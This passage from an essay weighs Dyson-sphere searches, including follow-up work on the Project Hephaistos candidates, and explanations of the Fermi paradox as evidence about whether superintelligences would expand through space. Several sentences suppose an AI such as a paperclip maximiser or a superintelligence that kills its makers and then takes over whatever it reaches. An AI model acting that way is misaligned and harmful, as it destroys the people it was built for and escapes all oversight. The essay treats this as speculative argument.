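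Finding no cases among 100,000 galaxies suggests, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate is below about 1 in 33,000. This limit applies only to nearby galaxies where machines use nearly all the starlight and release it as heat at temperatures the search could detect. A galaxy where machines used a tenth of the light could easily have been mistaken for an ordinary dusty one.

Searches of single stars can detect less complete swarms. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) reported seven candidates from about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. All seven were M dwarfs, small red stars of the most common kind. Their extra infrared light was consistent with swarms at 100 to 275 kelvin that caught 7 to 17 per cent of the star's output.

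Follow-up work has explained most of them. The third *Project Hephaistos* paper (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found that the stars themselves were ordinary. Young stars often have warm discs of dust, but these stars showed no signs of youth, so the infrared light remained unexplained.

The likely explanation is a chance alignment, because WISE's images are blurry at these wavelengths and a dusty galaxy far behind a star can blend into it. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) examined a radio source near candidate G and found that it was a distant galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared each star's position with the centre of its infrared light and found strong evidence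 of background objects for candidates B and C and weaker evidence for A.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope for the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper. The telescope's sharper images showed a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. The galaxies produced the extra infrared light, and the stars had no detectable excess of their own.

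That leaves only candidate F without any sign of a background galaxy. This isn't strong evidence for a swarm, because Ren and colleagues had found no obvious problem with D or E either.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the original team expected so few false alarms. The chance of a suitable galaxy lying close enough to a given star was about 1 in 80,000. The team applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But some of those stars were detected at those wavelengths only because a background galaxy made them look brighter. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 false alarms. That is probably too many, since other checks would have removed some of these galaxies, but background galaxies could plausibly account for all seven candidates.

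Five million stars is only about one in 50,000 of those in the Milky Way. The search also began with stars visible in ordinary light, so it would miss a swarm that hid its star completely.

### Perhaps nobody else is there

The simplest explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations is that civilisations like ours are extremely rare. Scientists are so uncertain about some of the steps towards a civilisation, such as how often life begins, that multiplying single best guesses gives a misleading answer. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord made this point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), challenging the older argument that with so many stars there must be many civilisations, even if each step is unlikely.

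For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a galaxy like ours typically has 100 civilisations and a 90 per cent chance that it has only one. There is then a 90 per cent chance that we are alone, so an empty sky shouldn't surprise anyone, even though the average of almost 11 civilisations makes it look very surprising.

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that their results make this explanation harder to accept. If probes can cross between galaxies, civilisations have to be rare across millions of galaxies, not only in ours. They could still be that rare, since nobody knows how unlikely the first living cell was.

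If nobody else has ever built a superintelligence, our seeing no sign of one is not evidence that one built here wouldn't expand.

### Perhaps they travel too fast to see

Another possibility is that expanding civilisations exist but move so quickly that their light reaches a place only shortly before they do. Robin Hanson and colleagues developed this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In their model, "loud" civilisations expand, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from appearing there. Anyone who sees no sign of aliens must therefore live somewhere that loud civilisations haven't reached.

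Suppose an expansion began a certain time ago at speed v. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the share of possible starting points from which we could see it before it reached us is

1 − (v/c)³

where c is the speed of light. This is 87.5 per cent at half the speed of light, 49 per cent at 80 per cent of it, and only 3 per cent at 99 per cent. An expansion that began 100 million light-years away would be visible for 100 million years before it arrived if it moved at half the speed of light, but for only about a million years if it moved at 99 per cent.

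This explanation is consistent with the claim and assumes part of it, since the civilisations in the model take over everything they reach. It also limits how far any one of them could expand, so a paperclip maximiser from Earth might eventually reach space that another civilisation already occupies. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord, 2021) models civilisations that expand at a constant speed until they run into each other or cosmic expansion cuts them off. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) found that almost any such civilisation we could plausibly detect would already limit our future expansion.

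The explanation works only if nearly all expansion is very fast. If some civilisations travelled at half the speed of light, as Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes would, they should be much easier to see coming.

### Perhaps they don't want to expand

The remaining explanation would count most against the claim. Civilisations might be common and able to build superintelligent systems, but those systems might have goals that can be fully satisfied, or might stay at home for some other reason.

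Armstrong and Sandberg object that this requires nearly everyone to make the same choice. A single group that wanted to expand could start the process with a small share of an advanced civilisation's energy. Some groups might leave to escape a dominant one. A civilisation that had no use for other galaxies might still send probes to stop its own dissidents, or unknown aliens, from getting there first.

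This argument is good for large and varied societies, but weaker for a world run by one superintelligence with a satiable goal, because that system could stop everyone else from expanding. To explain why we see no sign of expansion, every civilisation would still have to end up with such a system or with no superintelligence at all. That is unlikely if goals vary a great deal, but less unlikely if the same features of training or evolution shape them everywhere.

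A system could also expand without being visible. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it might build a single swarm in each galaxy and leave quiet probes elsewhere to prevent rivals from appearing. Such a system would control its surroundings but leave most of them unchanged. Sandberg has also suggested that advanced civilisations might wait for the universe to cool, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. But a civilisation that planned to use the stars' energy later would have good reason to collect and store it now, so waiting is not a reason to leave stars burning.

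Civilisations might instead destroy themselves. Nuclear wars or plagues could explain the silence if they always happened before a civilisation launched its first probes. A superintelligence that killed its makers is a poor explanation, though, because one with an open-ended goal would then expand in their place.

### How much the silence tells us

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there are no other civilisations near enough to see and that there are thousands. They also think it equally likely that civilisations nearly always produce a visible, expanding system and that they never do. An empty sky rules out only one of the four combinations, thousands of civilisations that nearly always produce such systems. Civilisations never produce them in two of the three remaining combinations, so the probability that they never do rises from a half to two thirds. If the person had started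 out 90 per cent sure that there were no other civilisations near enough to see, that probability would rise only to about 53 per cent.

Seeing no sign of expansion is therefore only weak evidence against the claim, unless we have other reasons to think civilisations are common. The evidence is weaker still because expansion may be too fast to see.

These searches also test only the largest versions of the claim. If machines covered all the land on a planet like the Earth with solar panels, they would use about one part in 60 billion of their star's output. None of them could detect that, even around the nearest stars.
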